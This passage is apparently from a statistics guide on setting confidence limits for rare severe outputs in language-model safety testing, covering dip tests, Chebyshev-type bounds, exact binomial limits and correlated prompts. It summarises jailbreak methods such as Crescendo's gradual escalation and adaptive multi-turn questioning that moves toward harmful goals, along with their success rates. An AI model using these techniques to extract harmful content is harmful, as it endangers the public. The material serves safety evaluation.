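However, refused runs didn't always score 0. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 87% of the tasks and had a mean score of 0.137, but perfect scores on the other 13% would have contributed only 0.13. Yildirim counted a run as refused if the model refused at any point, so a model could earn points for early steps and refuse later. Haiku's average on the runs it didn't refuse may therefore be lower than 0.90. Haiku's scores probably have two peaks, but these averages can't prove it.

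Labels with several grades are more direct evidence. In *MUSE*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) put 200 harmful requests to six models and had a judge sort each reply into five categories. With direct requests, an average of 3.1% of replies complied fully and 1.3% partly, while nearly all the rest refused. Full compliance was more common than partial compliance in four models and equally common in the other two. So the average rate falls from refusal to partial compliance, then rises for full compliance.

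The judge's labels may overstate this rise. In a separate sample of replies from longer attacks, human annotators agreed with only 58% of its full-compliance labels, and most of the uncertainty was about whether compliance was full or partial. If the same error rate applied to direct requests, partial compliance could be more common than full compliance. The annotators also often disagreed with one another about where full compliance begins.

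The shape also depends on the attack. Wang and colleagues recorded the most harmful reply in each of about 1,190 runs per method, with up to ten turns per run:

| Attack method | Full compliance | Partial compliance | Indirect refusal | Direct refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR (rewrites a single prompt after each failure) | 74.8% | 18.1% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| Crescendo (escalates gradually over a conversation) | 28.5% | 44.1% | 27.5% | 0.0% |
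| Violent Durian (applies pressure from the first turn) | 27.5% | 8.7% | 41.6% | 22.1% |

Violent Durian's scores had two clear peaks with few partial answers between them, while Crescendo's had a single peak in the middle. Attacks like Crescendo, which lead a model on step by step, seem to draw out many incomplete answers, so the argument that models either refuse or comply in full doesn't apply to them.

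Partial answers are also common on some subjects without an elaborate attack. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested 18 frontier models on biology questions, including dual-use questions, whose answers could help legitimate researchers or attackers. Nine models refused fewer than half of the dual-use questions and partially answered at least 10% of them. The partial answers ranged from a full synthesis protocol with a disclaimer to a pointer towards harmless information, so a severity judge might give them scores across much of the scale.

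Some of the peaks come from the scoring method. StrongREJECT's judge rates how specific and how convincing a reply is, and the score is the average of the two ratings. According to *GuidedBench* (2025), the formula sets the score to 0 if the judge finds a refusal. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reprints the judge's instructions, which are to choose the higher rating when in doubt. Together, the zeros for refusals and the higher ratings for doubtful cases can leave a gap between low and high scores even if the harmfulness of the replies varies smoothly.

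A finer scale may not make severity scores meet the single-peak condition. In *No-Harm-Jury*, every judge model received the same continuous scale from 0 to 1, but each used its own limited set of values. Such scores fail the condition, just as scores on a five-value scale do.

### Why a sample can't establish a single peak

A tester who has the raw scores can check them for a second peak. The best-known check is the dip test, which J. A. Hartigan and P. M. Hartigan published in 1985. *Z-Dip* (Di Martino, Cinelli and Cerqueti, 2025) explains how it works. The tester plots, for each score, the fraction of outputs at or below it. If the distribution has one peak, this curve gets steeper up to the peak and flatter after it. A second peak makes the curve steepen again.

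The "dip" is the largest vertical gap between the observed curve and the closest curve with the single-peaked shape. The tester compares it with the dips of samples of the same size simulated from a uniform distribution. If the observed dip is larger than 95% of the simulated ones, the tester rejects the single-peak assumption.

The dip test works well when both peaks are large. In simulations with two peaks that held 70% and 30% of the values, Di Martino and colleagues found that it rejected the hypothesis of a single peak in 97% of samples with only 20 to 50 values. But a peak that holds 0.3% of outputs adds at most about 0.0015 to the dip, because a single-peaked curve can pass halfway up the step that the peak creates. That is much smaller than the dip of about 0.01 that samples of 1,000 from a uniform distribution typically have by chance.

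Di Martino and colleagues illustrate this with two similar distributions, each with a very faint second peak. The dip test classified a sample of 1,000 values as single-peaked and a sample of 100,000 as having more than one peak. They regard the result for the larger sample as a nuisance, since the second peak is too small to matter in their work on political opinions. They therefore average the test over small random subsets, which classifies both samples as single-peaked. Someone looking for rare harms should not apply this correction, because the faint peak may contain all the severe outputs.

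No test can detect a peak if the sample contains no outputs from it. If a peak holds a fraction p of outputs, n independent draws will all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 37% when p = 1/n. A sample of 1,000 outputs has a 5% chance of missing the 0.3% peak in the example and a 74% chance of missing a peak a tenth as large.

Donoho (1988), in *One-Sided Inference about Functionals of a Density*, showed that the difficulty is general. Data can support the claim, with 95% confidence, that a distribution has at least three peaks, but they can't support a maximum number of peaks without further assumptions. For any single-peaked distribution, there are almost identical distributions with a tiny extra peak, and we can't reliably tell them apart from a finite sample.

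Newer methods have the same limitation. *E-values and sequential power-one tests for monotonicity and unimodality* (2026) describes a test for whether whole-number data come from a distribution with a single peak. A tester can repeat it as each new value arrives while keeping the overall chance of a false alarm at or below a chosen level. If the distribution has more than one peak, the test will eventually detect this with probability 1. But there is no limit on how many outputs this could take, so a tester who has seen no alarm after 10,000 outputs can't conclude that there is only one peak.

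A tester needs about 3/p outputs to be 95% sure of seeing at least one from a peak that holds a fraction p of outputs. With that many scores, the tester can also estimate the rate of severe outputs by counting, without assuming a single peak. The Vysochanskij–Petunin bound is therefore most useful to someone who has a separate reason to expect a single peak, such as a known mechanism that produces the scores. There is no obvious reason of this kind for harm scores, and evaluations of language models do not appear to use the bound.

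### When the mean and standard deviation are estimates

The calculations so far have used the exact mean and standard deviation, but developers normally estimate them from a sample. Suppose the developer of the two-peak model tests 1,000 outputs and none come from the peak at 0.8. The sample mean will be about 0.0076 and the standard deviation about 0.025, so the threshold appears to be 29.7 standard deviations above the mean instead of 14.8. Cantelli's formula gives 1,130 severe outputs per million and the Vysochanskij–Petunin formula gives about 500, but the true rate is still 3,000.

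In 1984 Saw, Yang and Mo published a version of Chebyshev's inequality that uses the sample mean and sample standard deviation instead of the true values, and Kabán later simplified it. It bounds the probability that the next output's severity score falls more than a given number of sample standard deviations from the sample mean. It requires only that the outputs are independent draws from the same distribution. Stellato, Van Parys and Goulart (2015) give a short proof of a more general form in *Multivariate Chebyshev Inequality with Estimated Mean and Variance*.

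The proof treats the n outputs in the sample and the next output as one group of n + 1. Chebyshev's inequality holds exactly for the group's own mean and standard deviation, so at most (n + 1)/k² of the scores can lie k or more standard deviations from that mean. We can round this bound down because the number of such scores is a whole number. Since the draws are independent and come from the same distribution, the next output is equally likely to be any member of the group. The probability that it is one of the distant scores is therefore at most the rounded bound divided by n + 1.

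Some algebra then replaces the mean and standard deviation of the group with those of the first n outputs. Without the rounding, the probability that the next score lies λ or more sample standard deviations from the sample mean is at most

(1/λ²)(1 − 1/n²) + 1/n

The first term is almost the same as Chebyshev's 1/λ². The second arises because the mean and standard deviation are estimated, and it doesn't shrink as the threshold moves further from the mean. Rounding lowers the limit slightly, but never below 1/(n + 1), because however tightly the first n scores cluster, one score in the group of n + 1 could be extreme, and it has a one in n + 1 chance of coming last.

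The table gives the rounded limits per million outputs for a threshold 14.8 sample standard deviations from the mean, and the lowest limit the inequality can give at any distance.

| Outputs in the sample | Limit at 14.8 standard deviations | Lowest possible limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 999 |
| 10,000 | 4,600 | 100 |
| Mean and σ known exactly | 4,570 | no minimum |

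Estimating the mean and standard deviation from 1,000 outputs raises the limit by less than 10%, but estimating them from 100 more than doubles it. With 1,000 outputs, the limit stops falling once the threshold is about 32 standard deviations from the mean.

Ranking the outputs by score gives the same minimum without using the mean or standard deviation. Among n + 1 independent outputs from the same distribution, each is equally likely to have the highest score. The chance that the next output scores higher than all of the first n is therefore at most 1/(n + 1), since ties can only lower it. For 1,000 outputs, this limit is 999 per million, a fifth of the limit from the sample mean and standard deviation in the example. It holds even for distributions without a finite variance. Applying it requires the highest score, which is therefore the most useful additional number to request from the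 developer.

This bound helps only if the highest score is below the threshold, in which case a severe output would be a new record. The chance that none of 1,000 outputs is severe and the next one is severe is at most one in 1,001.

This probability covers drawing both the sample and one more output, so it is not an upper limit on the harm rate of a particular model that has just passed the test. The two-peak model, whose rate is 3,000 per million, passes a test of 1,000 outputs about 5% of the time. After it passes, the chance that its next output is severe is still 3,000 per million, three times 1/1,001. The average over all tests stays low only because such a model usually fails. The inequality by Saw, Yang and Mo also bounds a probability averaged over samples.

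To get a confidence limit on the rate itself, a tester can first put an upper limit on the true mean. *TEL'M* (2024), a guide to testing language models, recommends Hoeffding's inequality for measurements between 0 and 1. In its one-sided form, the true mean exceeds the sample mean by more than √(ln 20/(2n)) in at most 5% of tests. For 1,000 outputs with a sample mean of 0.01, the upper limit on the true mean is 0.049. Markov's inequality then gives a harm rate of at most 6.5%, or 65,000 per million. This limit holds with at least 95% confidence, but it is 13 times higher than the figure from Saw, Yang and Mo.

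### How small the spread must be for one in a million

Chebyshev's inequality gives a bound of one in a million only at 1,000 standard deviations from the mean, so σ in the example would have to be 0.00074 or less, about a seventieth of the reported value. The two-sided Vysochanskij–Petunin bound allows a σ of up to 0.0011, which is still far below the reported value.

Even a few mildly harmful outputs can make the spread larger than this. Suppose a model scores 0 on almost everything, so its mean is close to 0. Chebyshev's inequality can then give a limit of one in a million only if σ is at most 0.00075. If nine outputs in a million score 0.25, the lowest score above zero on a five-value scale, σ reaches 0.00075. With a tenth such output, the inequality can no longer give that limit, even if the model never produces anything worse.

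A σ that small would also have to be known exactly. If it were estimated from a sample, the bound by Saw, Yang and Mo could be as low as one in a million only if the sample had at least 999,999 outputs. A tester who had scored that many could count the severe ones directly instead of using a bound.

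## Setting an upper limit from a count of severe outputs

Counting severe outputs turns each severity score into a yes/no label. This discards the difference between a mildly harmful output and a harmless one, but it makes the statistics much simpler.

For such labels, Cantelli's bound equals the harm rate itself. Markov's inequality gives the same answer from the mean alone, so the standard deviation adds nothing. A tester who puts the observed fraction of severe outputs into either formula gets the same fraction back, which is zero if the test found no severe outputs. A useful limit has to allow for the possibility that the test missed severe outputs by chance.

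### The exact binomial limit

Suppose a tester draws n independent outputs, each with the same probability p of being severe. The number of severe outputs, X, then has a binomial distribution. The chance of seeing x or fewer is

P(X ≤ x) = the sum, for j from 0 to x, of C(n, j) pʲ(1−p)ⁿ⁻ʲ

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the n outputs are severe. This chance falls as p rises. The exact 95% upper limit is the value of p at which it has fallen to 5%. At any higher rate, a count as low as the observed one would occur in fewer than one test in 20. C. J. Clopper and E. S. Pearson published the method in 1934.

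For any true rate p and any n, the limit falls below p in fewer than 5% of tests. It does so only if the count is so low that, at rate p, the chance of that count or a lower one is under 5%. If x* is the highest such count, the limit is wrong only when the test produces x* or fewer severe outputs, and the chance of that is under 5%. This argument doesn't use the normal curve.

When no output is severe, the sum has one term, (1−p)ⁿ. Setting it to 0.05 gives

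p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If none of n outputs is severe, the 95% upper limit on the rate of severe outputs is the value of p that solves (1−p)^n = 0.05. For 10,000 outputs, the limit is 0.030%, or about 300 per million. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1−p) = ln 0.05 = −2.996. For small p, ln(1−p) is close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. This approximation is slightly too high, so it errs on the safe side. For 30 outputs with none severe, it gives 10%, while the exact limit is 9.5%.

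Medicine has used the rule for decades. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urged surgeons to remember it whenever a paper reports a complication rate of zero. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, says that regulators also expect it for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and that it can overstate how often those side effects occur. A trial of 300 patients with no cases gives a limit of 1%, even if the drug never causes the side effect.

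A few severe outputs raise the limit less than one might expect:

| Severe outputs seen | 95% upper limit | In a test of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 0.030% |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 0.047% |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 0.063% |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 0.105% |
| 10 | 17.0/n | 0.170% |

Statistical software computes these limits as the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters x + 1 and n − x. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) applies this formula to AI judges that screen for attacks, where x is the number of attacks the judge missed and n is the number of malicious examples it was tested on. These examples were not used to generate the judge's instructions.

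Many papers report a two-sided interval, which also has a lower limit. The lower limit is the rate at which a count as high as the observed one would be surprising. A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, so its upper limit after a test with no severe outputs is 3.7/n instead of the one-sided 3.0/n. Readers who compare limits from different papers need to check whether each limit is one-sided or two-sided.

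Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, computed two-sided 99% limits for a single prompt that they sent to a model repeatedly. With the model's randomness set fairly low, they saw no harmful outputs, so the lower limit stayed at zero. With more randomness, they saw four, and the limits jumped as these appeared. Such jumps are unavoidable, because an upper limit falls gradually while outputs are clean and rises sharply at the first severe one. For a one-sided 95% limit, that rise is more than half, from 3.0/n to 4.7/n.

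### Six limits from one clean test

A tester could also compute limits other than the exact one. The table compares six methods applied to 10,000 independent outputs, none of them severe. All give a 95% upper limit except the three-sigma interval, which has a nominal confidence of 99.7%.

| Method | Calculation | Upper limit on the harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Simple three-sigma interval | 0 + 3√(0 × 1/10,000) | 0 |
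| Exact binomial | 1 − 0.05^(1/10,000) | 0.030% |
| Empirical Bernstein | 7 ln 40/(3 × 9,999) | 0.086% |
| Cantelli | 19/10,019 | 0.19% |
| Chebyshev | 20/10,020 | 0.20% |
| Hoeffding | √(ln 20/20,000) | 1.2% |

The simple three-sigma interval is the observed fraction, p̂, plus or minus three standard errors. The standard error, √(p̂(1−p̂)/n), is the estimated standard deviation of p̂. When p̂ is zero, the standard error is also zero, and the interval shrinks to a single point.

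Chebyshev's inequality limits how far p̂ is likely to lie from the true rate, but it measures the distance in true standard deviations, √(p(1−p)/n), which depend on the unknown p. The solution is to leave p in the formula and solve for it. Setting 1/k² to 5% gives k² = 20, so with at least 95% probability,

(p̂ − p)² < 20p(1−p)/n

The upper limit is the value of p at which the two sides are equal. When p̂ = 0, the equation is p² = 20p(1−p)/n, which gives p = 20/(n + 20).

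An upper limit is wrong only if the observed fraction is too low, so the tester can use Cantelli's one-sided inequality instead. Setting 1/(1+k²) to 5% gives k² = 19 and a limit of 19/(n + 19). Both limits are more than six times the exact one. A larger test doesn't reduce this ratio, because all three limits fall in proportion to 1/n.

The same algebra with a value of k from the normal curve gives the Wilson limit, published in 1927. Five percent of a normal distribution lies more than 1.645 standard deviations below the mean, so k² is 2.71 and the limit is 2.71/(n + 2.71), or 0.027% for n = 10,000. This is a little too low. If the true rate is just above 0.027%, a test of 10,000 produces no severe outputs 6.7% of the time, so the limit falls below the true rate more often than the intended 5%. The limit stays above zero because it uses the standard deviation implied by each candidate rate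 instead of the one estimated from the sample. With k = 3, the limit is 0.09%.

*Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization* (Maurer and Pontil, 2009) starts from a form of Hoeffding's inequality that adds √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) to the sample mean, where δ is the permitted chance of error. The inequality applies to any quantity between 0 and 1 and does not depend on how much the values vary, so its limit is the same distance above the mean for a model that almost never produces severe outputs as for one that does so half the time. The added term shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. A test a hundred times larger would lower the Hoeffding limit tenfold and the other nonzero limits a hundredfold.

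Maurer and Pontil's own inequality, known as an empirical Bernstein bound, takes the observed variation into account. It adds

√(2V ln(2/δ)/n) + 7 ln(2/δ)/(3(n−1))

to the sample mean, where V is the sample variance. In a clean test V is zero, so only the second term remains. The proof combines two inequalities, one that bounds the mean if the true variance is known and one that bounds the true variance using the sample variance, and it gives each of them half the permitted chance of error. *Sharp Matrix Empirical Bernstein Inequalities* (2024) calculates that this equal split makes 95% intervals about 11% longer than necessary in large samples.

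The empirical Bernstein bound has no advantage over the exact limit for yes/no labels, but it also works for severity scores. For a sample of 1,000 scores with a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality put the true mean at no more than 0.049, which led to a harm rate of at most 6.5%. The empirical Bernstein limit on the mean is 0.023, and Markov's inequality then gives a harm rate of at most 3.1%. If the developer also reports that none of the 1,000 outputs was severe, the exact limit on the harm rate is 0.30%, about a tenth of the limit obtained from the mean and standard deviation.

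### When the three-sigma interval fails

Suppose the true harm rate is one in 1,000 and a tester draws 1,000 outputs. The chance that none is severe is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. When that happens, the three-sigma interval is a single point at zero and misses the true rate. When the test does find severe outputs, the interval nearly always contains the true rate, so its overall coverage is about 63%, although its nominal confidence is 99.7%. Using five or ten standard errors instead of three would not help, because the estimated standard error is zero when the test finds no severe outputs.

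McGrath and Burke (2021), in *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*, calculated how often the ordinary 95% version of this interval, which uses 1.96 standard errors, contains the true rate. It does so 45.2% of the time when the rate is one in 1,000 and there are about 600 trials, and 21.3% of the time when the rate is one in 10,000 and there are about 2,400 trials. Both percentages are almost exactly the chance of seeing at least one event in that many trials.

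The interval's coverage, meaning how often it contains the true rate, improves as the expected number of events grows. In McGrath and Burke's calculations, coverage was 93.3% with 15 expected events and reached 95% with about 96.

Evaluations of language models still often use this interval. The usual justification is the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent values is approximately normal. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the interval by simulation. They drew 100 true success rates evenly between 0 and 1. For each rate, they generated 200 artificial datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 in all. They then checked how often intervals from several methods contained the true rate.

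With 100 questions, the 95% interval based on the normal curve contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and it did worse on smaller datasets. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed data many times, also contained it too rarely. The Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval came close to 95% at every dataset size. The exact interval is wider, so it contained the true rate more than 95% of the time. The normal-based intervals also failed on a real benchmark of 20 questions about using software tools, where some had zero width and others extended below 0% or above 100%.

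The shortfall of 2.5 percentage points is weak evidence about rare events, because on average only one of the 100 simulated rates would lie below 1%. Bowyer and colleagues advise against the normal-based interval when a test has fewer than a few hundred questions, but they deliberately give no exact cutoff. For harm rates, the number of severe outputs matters much more than the size of the test. A test of 1,000 outputs is too small if the rate is one in 1,000, and a test of 100,000 is too small if the rate is one in a million.

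Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Bayesian interval over the exact one, which they consider too conservative. The exact limit is conservative because counts are whole numbers, so its chance of error is usually below 5% rather than exactly 5%. With 10,000 outputs and a true rate of 0.04%, for example, the limit is too low only when the test finds no severe outputs, which happens 1.8% of the time. McGrath and Burke found that estimating a rate to within 40% of its value takes about 40% more trials with the exact interval than with the simple one. The extra trials seem worthwhile for an upper limit on severe harm, since the Wilson limit can be wrong more often than stated.

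The problem with the Bayesian interval is that its upper limit depends on the choice of prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each rate was before the test. Bowyer and colleagues use a uniform prior, under which all rates from 0 to 1 are equally plausible. After 10,000 outputs with none severe, it gives a 95% upper limit of 0.030%, the same as the exact limit. But Jeffreys' prior, which statisticians also regard as neutral, gives 0.019%. If the true rate is 0.02%, a test of 10,000 outputs has a 14% chance of containing no severe ones, and the limit from Jeffreys' prior would then be below the true rate.

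Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, object that different supposedly neutral priors can lead to conflicting advice, and they recommend a prior that includes what the analyst already knows. They also argue that cautious upper limits can lead to bad decisions. Suppose one safeguard has no failures in 1,000 outputs and another has 200 failures in 100,000. Their exact limits are 0.30% and 0.22%, so a developer who picks the lower limit will choose the second. But the second fails about 0.2% of the time. The first probably fails less often, and its limit is higher only because it was tested on fewer outputs.

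### When the three-sigma interval works

The three-sigma interval works well when the test contains many severe outputs. Suppose a judge finds 500 severe outputs in 100,000. The observed fraction is 0.5%, with a standard error of 0.022 percentage points. The next table compares intervals at a nominal confidence of 99.73% for this example and for a smaller one with five severe outputs in 1,000.

| Method | 500 in 100,000 | 5 in 1,000 |
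|---|---|---|
| Simple three-sigma | 0.433% to 0.567% | −0.17% to 1.17% |
| Exact binomial | 0.436% to 0.571% | 0.08% to 1.6% |

With 500 severe outputs, the two intervals are nearly the same, and the three-sigma interval is easier to calculate by hand. When there are only five, its upper end is about a quarter too low.

Chebyshev's inequality gives too wide an interval in the larger test. To guarantee 99.73% confidence, it requires 19.2 standard deviations instead of three. Solving for the rate as before gives an interval from 0.22% to 1.15%. A developer who relied on this interval would conclude that the true rate might be more than twice the observed rate, although the data almost rule this out.

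### Why the exact limit is distribution-free

For yes/no labels, Chebyshev's limit is no safer than the exact limit, even though Chebyshev's inequality holds for any distribution with a finite variance and the exact limit uses the binomial. A label that can only be 0 or 1 is fully described by the probability of a 1. If the outputs are independent and each has the same probability of being severe, the count must therefore be binomial, and the exact limit requires no further assumption about the shape of the distribution.

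Chebyshev's limit is higher because it also allows for distributions of the count that independent labels can't produce. Its one technical advantage is that it doesn't require full independence. The derivation uses only the variance of the observed fraction, so it is enough that no two outputs are correlated. This rarely helps in practice, because similar prompts tend to succeed or fail together, and that correlation invalidates both limits.

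The outputs must also have the same probability of being severe, but some prompts are far more likely than others to produce severe outputs. Picking a prompt at random for each output solves this, because every output then has the same chance of being severe before its prompt is drawn, and that chance is the harm rate.

If the tester instead runs through a fixed list once, each output has its own probability pᵢ of being severe, and the chance of a clean test is the product of all the terms (1−pᵢ). For a given average, a product is largest when all its terms are equal, so this chance is at most (1−p̄)ⁿ, where p̄ is the average rate over the list. That is the chance of a clean test if every prompt had the rate p̄, so the zero-event limit still holds for the average, though not for each prompt separately. A list of 10,000 prompts with a limit of 0.030% could include one that produces a severe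 output half the time.

### How many outputs a target rate requires

A tester can show with 95% confidence that a harm rate is below a target by testing about three divided by the target outputs and finding no harmful ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the exact numbers: 299 outputs for a rate of one in 100, 2,995 for one in 1,000, 29,956 for one in 10,000 and 299,572 for one in 100,000.

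Kaur compared these numbers with the sizes of eight widely used evaluation suites. Seven have at least 299 prompts, but the largest has 2,100, so none is large enough for a target of one in 1,000. A clean run on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, gives an upper limit of 0.57%, or about one in 174. A model with a true rate of one in 1,000 would have a 59% chance of producing no harmful outputs on it.

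These are the smallest tests that could meet each target, and a model that comfortably meets the target may still fail them. Suppose the target is one in 10,000 and the model's true rate is half that. A test of 29,956 outputs will contain 1.5 severe ones on average, and it will be clean only 22% of the time. A tester can reduce the risk of failing a good model by planning a larger test that tolerates a few severe outputs:

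| Severe outputs allowed | Outputs needed | Chance of passing at half the target rate | Chance of passing at a tenth of the target rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 47,400 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 63,000 | 39% | 97% |
| 5 | 105,100 | 57% | over 99.9% |

Each of these tests has a 5% chance of passing a model whose rate is exactly at the target. If the tester expects the model's rate to be a tenth of the target, allowing one severe output is probably worth the extra sampling. If the rate is half the target, even a test of 105,100 outputs has a more than 40% chance of failing the model.

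The tester has to choose a row before starting. Suppose a tester plans for 30,000 clean outputs, sees one severe output, and then extends the test to 47,400, hoping to see no more. The extension gives a model at the target rate a second chance to pass, which raises its overall chance of passing from 5% to 7.6%. Further extensions would raise it again.

### Limits on conversations with frontier models

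A trial can also be a whole conversation, in which an attacker can approach a dangerous subject through a series of harmless-looking questions. In *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) applied exact limits to such conversations. Of the 68 harmful goals they took from HarmBench, a public set of red-team tests, 28 were about chemical and biological weapons and 40 were about cybercrime. For each goal, they had language models write related but less harmful questions and kept 100.

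A confidence limit needs a defined distribution to sample from, and the space of possible conversations has no natural one. The researchers therefore specified four rules for generating a conversation of five questions:

- Pick questions at random, and with 20% probability put a jailbreak, a text designed to defeat the model's safety training, in front of each.
- Follow a chain in which each question is similar in meaning to the one before.
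- Follow such a chain, but end on a question close to the harmful goal.
- Adapt to the model, by tending to move closer to the goal after an answer and further away after a refusal.

For each goal and rule, they sampled 50 conversations and had GPT-4o judge whether any reply gave away the harmful information. They then calculated an exact two-sided 95% confidence interval for the probability that a conversation drawn by that rule would contain such a reply. They counted each conversation as one trial because its replies depend on one another.

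They tested six models released in 2024 and 2025. The table gives the median limits across goals for three of them.

| Model | Subject and rule | Median lower limit | Median upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Cybercrime, random questions with jailbreaks | 72.1% | 93.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Cybercrime, chain ending near the goal | 19.5% | 46.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Chemical and biological, all four rules | 0.1% | 10.6% |
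| Nova Premier | Cybercrime, random questions with jailbreaks | 0.0% | 7.1% |

The lower limits are more informative than the upper limits in these results. Fifty conversations are enough to show that, for a typical cybercrime goal, DeepSeek-R1 gave away harmful information in most conversations of that kind. They are also enough to distinguish the two sets of Claude results, whose intervals don't overlap.

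The upper limits are much less informative. Nova Premier had no catastrophic conversations in 50, and its upper limit of 7.1% is the lowest the formula can give for that many conversations. Claude's interval of 0.1% to 10.6% corresponds to one catastrophic conversation in 50. To bring the upper limit down to one in 1,000, the researchers would have needed about 3,700 conversations for each goal and rule, none of them catastrophic. That is over 70 times as many as they ran.

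Each interval also applies only to its own rule. When the researchers made jailbreaks more frequent, the limits generally rose for DeepSeek-R1, Mistral-Large and Llama-3.3-70B and stayed low for Claude Sonnet 4 and gpt-oss-120b. An attacker who chooses questions in some other way could do better or worse than any of the four rules, and the confidence level doesn't account for this.

### Several kinds of harm at once

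Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues computed 272 intervals for each model, one for each combination of 68 goals and four rules. Each interval has at most a 5% chance of missing its true rate, so up to about 14 could be expected to miss. This doesn't much affect a median, but it matters to a tester who wants to say that no kind of harm exceeds some rate.

Suppose a tester checks each of n outputs for 16 kinds of harm, and some kinds never appear. For any one kind chosen in advance, if it never appears, the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of 3/n on its rate. It doesn't give 95% confidence that the limits hold for all the unseen kinds together. If all 16 kinds occurred independently, each at a true rate of 3/n, there would be a 56% chance that at least one went unseen, and the tester would then place its rate at or below the true value.

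The standard correction divides the permitted 5% error equally among the kinds of harm. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (Colombi, Beraha and colleagues, 2026) gives the resulting upper limit as ln(M/α)/n, where M is the number of kinds, α is the permitted error and n is the number of outputs. For 16 kinds and 95% confidence, the limit is 5.8/n, or 0.058% for 10,000 outputs. It holds simultaneously for all kinds that did not appear in the outputs, regardless of how the kinds are related.

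The correction has to count all 16 kinds, including those that appeared in the test. Counting only the unseen kinds would give a lower limit, but which kinds are unseen depends on the test results, so the limit would no longer have its stated confidence, as Colombi and colleagues point out. They also derive limits that use how often each of the other kinds appeared, which can be lower when most kinds have already appeared in the test. The simple limit grows slowly with the number of kinds. For 100 kinds of harm it is 7.6/n, about two and a half times the rule of three.

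## Checking the prompts, the judge and the match with real use

A confidence limit accounts for chance in drawing the sample, but not for prompts that fail together, a judge that mislabels outputs, or users who behave differently from testers. Kaur lists three requirements for using a test to predict how a model will behave in use: a large enough sample, test inputs that represent real ones, and robustness beyond the particular prompts tested. The exact binomial limit addresses only the first, and only if the trials are roughly independent.

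### Prompts that fail together

To produce 10,000 prompts, most testers write a few hundred templates and fill in different chemicals, targets or excuses. If one prompt from a template gets past the model's safety training, its variants probably will too, so 25 variants are weaker evidence than 25 unrelated prompts.

Suppose each template produces a family of m outputs, and let ρ be the correlation between the yes/no labels of two outputs from the same family. Each label has variance p(1−p), where p is the harm rate, and each ordered pair of outputs in a family adds a covariance of ρp(1−p). There are m(m−1) such pairs, so the number of severe outputs in a family has variance

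mp(1−p) + m(m−1)ρp(1−p) = mp(1−p) × [1 + (m−1)ρ]

If the outputs were independent, the variance would be mp(1−p). The factor in square brackets, 1 + (m−1)ρ, is the design effect. Dividing the sample size by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent outputs that would estimate the rate equally well.

For a rare harm, ρ is almost exactly the chance that a second output from a family is severe if the first one is. With ρ = 0.1 and families of 25 outputs, a tester who finds one severe output can expect 2.4 more among the other 24, for a total of 3.4, which is the design effect.

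The table applies this to a clean test of 10,000 prompts, written as 400 families of 25, with one output per prompt.

| Correlation within a family (ρ) | Design effect | Effective sample size | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.030% |
| 0.01 | 1.24 | 8,100 | 0.037% |
| 0.1 | 3.4 | 2,900 | 0.10% |
| 0.5 | 13 | 770 | 0.39% |
| 1 | 25 | 400 | 0.75% |

In the last row, each family passes or fails as a whole, so the tester effectively has 400 independent trials, and the limit is 25 times higher than it first appeared.

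The middle rows are approximations because the design effect comes from the variance, while the limit after a clean test depends on the chance of seeing no severe outputs. The approximations are conservative. With ρ at 0.1, severe outputs are hardest to detect if a few families produce them a tenth of the time and the rest never do. Even then, the test is equivalent to about 3,700 independent outputs, more than the 2,900 in the table.

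A clean test gives no information about ρ. A tester might estimate it from an earlier model that failed more often, or from milder harms in the same test, but either estimate may differ from the value for severe harm. Without such evidence, the safe course is to treat each family as one trial. If none of 400 independent families contains a severe output, the chance that a new family of 25 contains one is below 0.75% with 95% confidence. The chance that a single output is severe can't be higher than that.

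Dependence is easier to spot when a test does produce severe outputs. If ten severe outputs fell at random among the 400 families, the chance of any two sharing a family would be only about 10%. Finding all ten in two families would be clear evidence that prompts in the same family fail together. The severe outputs are also worth reading for a trick that several templates share, such as a role-play, because then the families aren't independent either.

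The remedy is to write more templates. With ρ at 0.1, generating ten times as many outputs from the same 400 families would raise the effective sample size only from 2,900 to 3,900, and no number of outputs could raise it above 4,000. Generating that same larger number of outputs from 4,000 families, with 25 outputs each, would raise it to 29,400.

To put an interval around a nonzero rate, the tester can resample whole families. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compares reviews of scientific papers, uses this method on 82 papers. Each of 10,000 rounds draws 82 papers at random with replacement, keeps each paper's data together, and recalculates the rate. The middle 95% of the results forms the interval. This method fails when a test finds no severe outputs, because every resample also has a rate of zero.

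Several responses to the same prompt also form a family. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 describes a test of 328 prompts with five responses each, in which four prompts drew at least one response judged harmful. The per-prompt rate is 1.2% (4 of 328). The per-response rate could be from 0.24% (4 of 1,640), if each of the four prompts drew one harmful response, to 1.2% (20 of 1,640), if all five responses to each were harmful.

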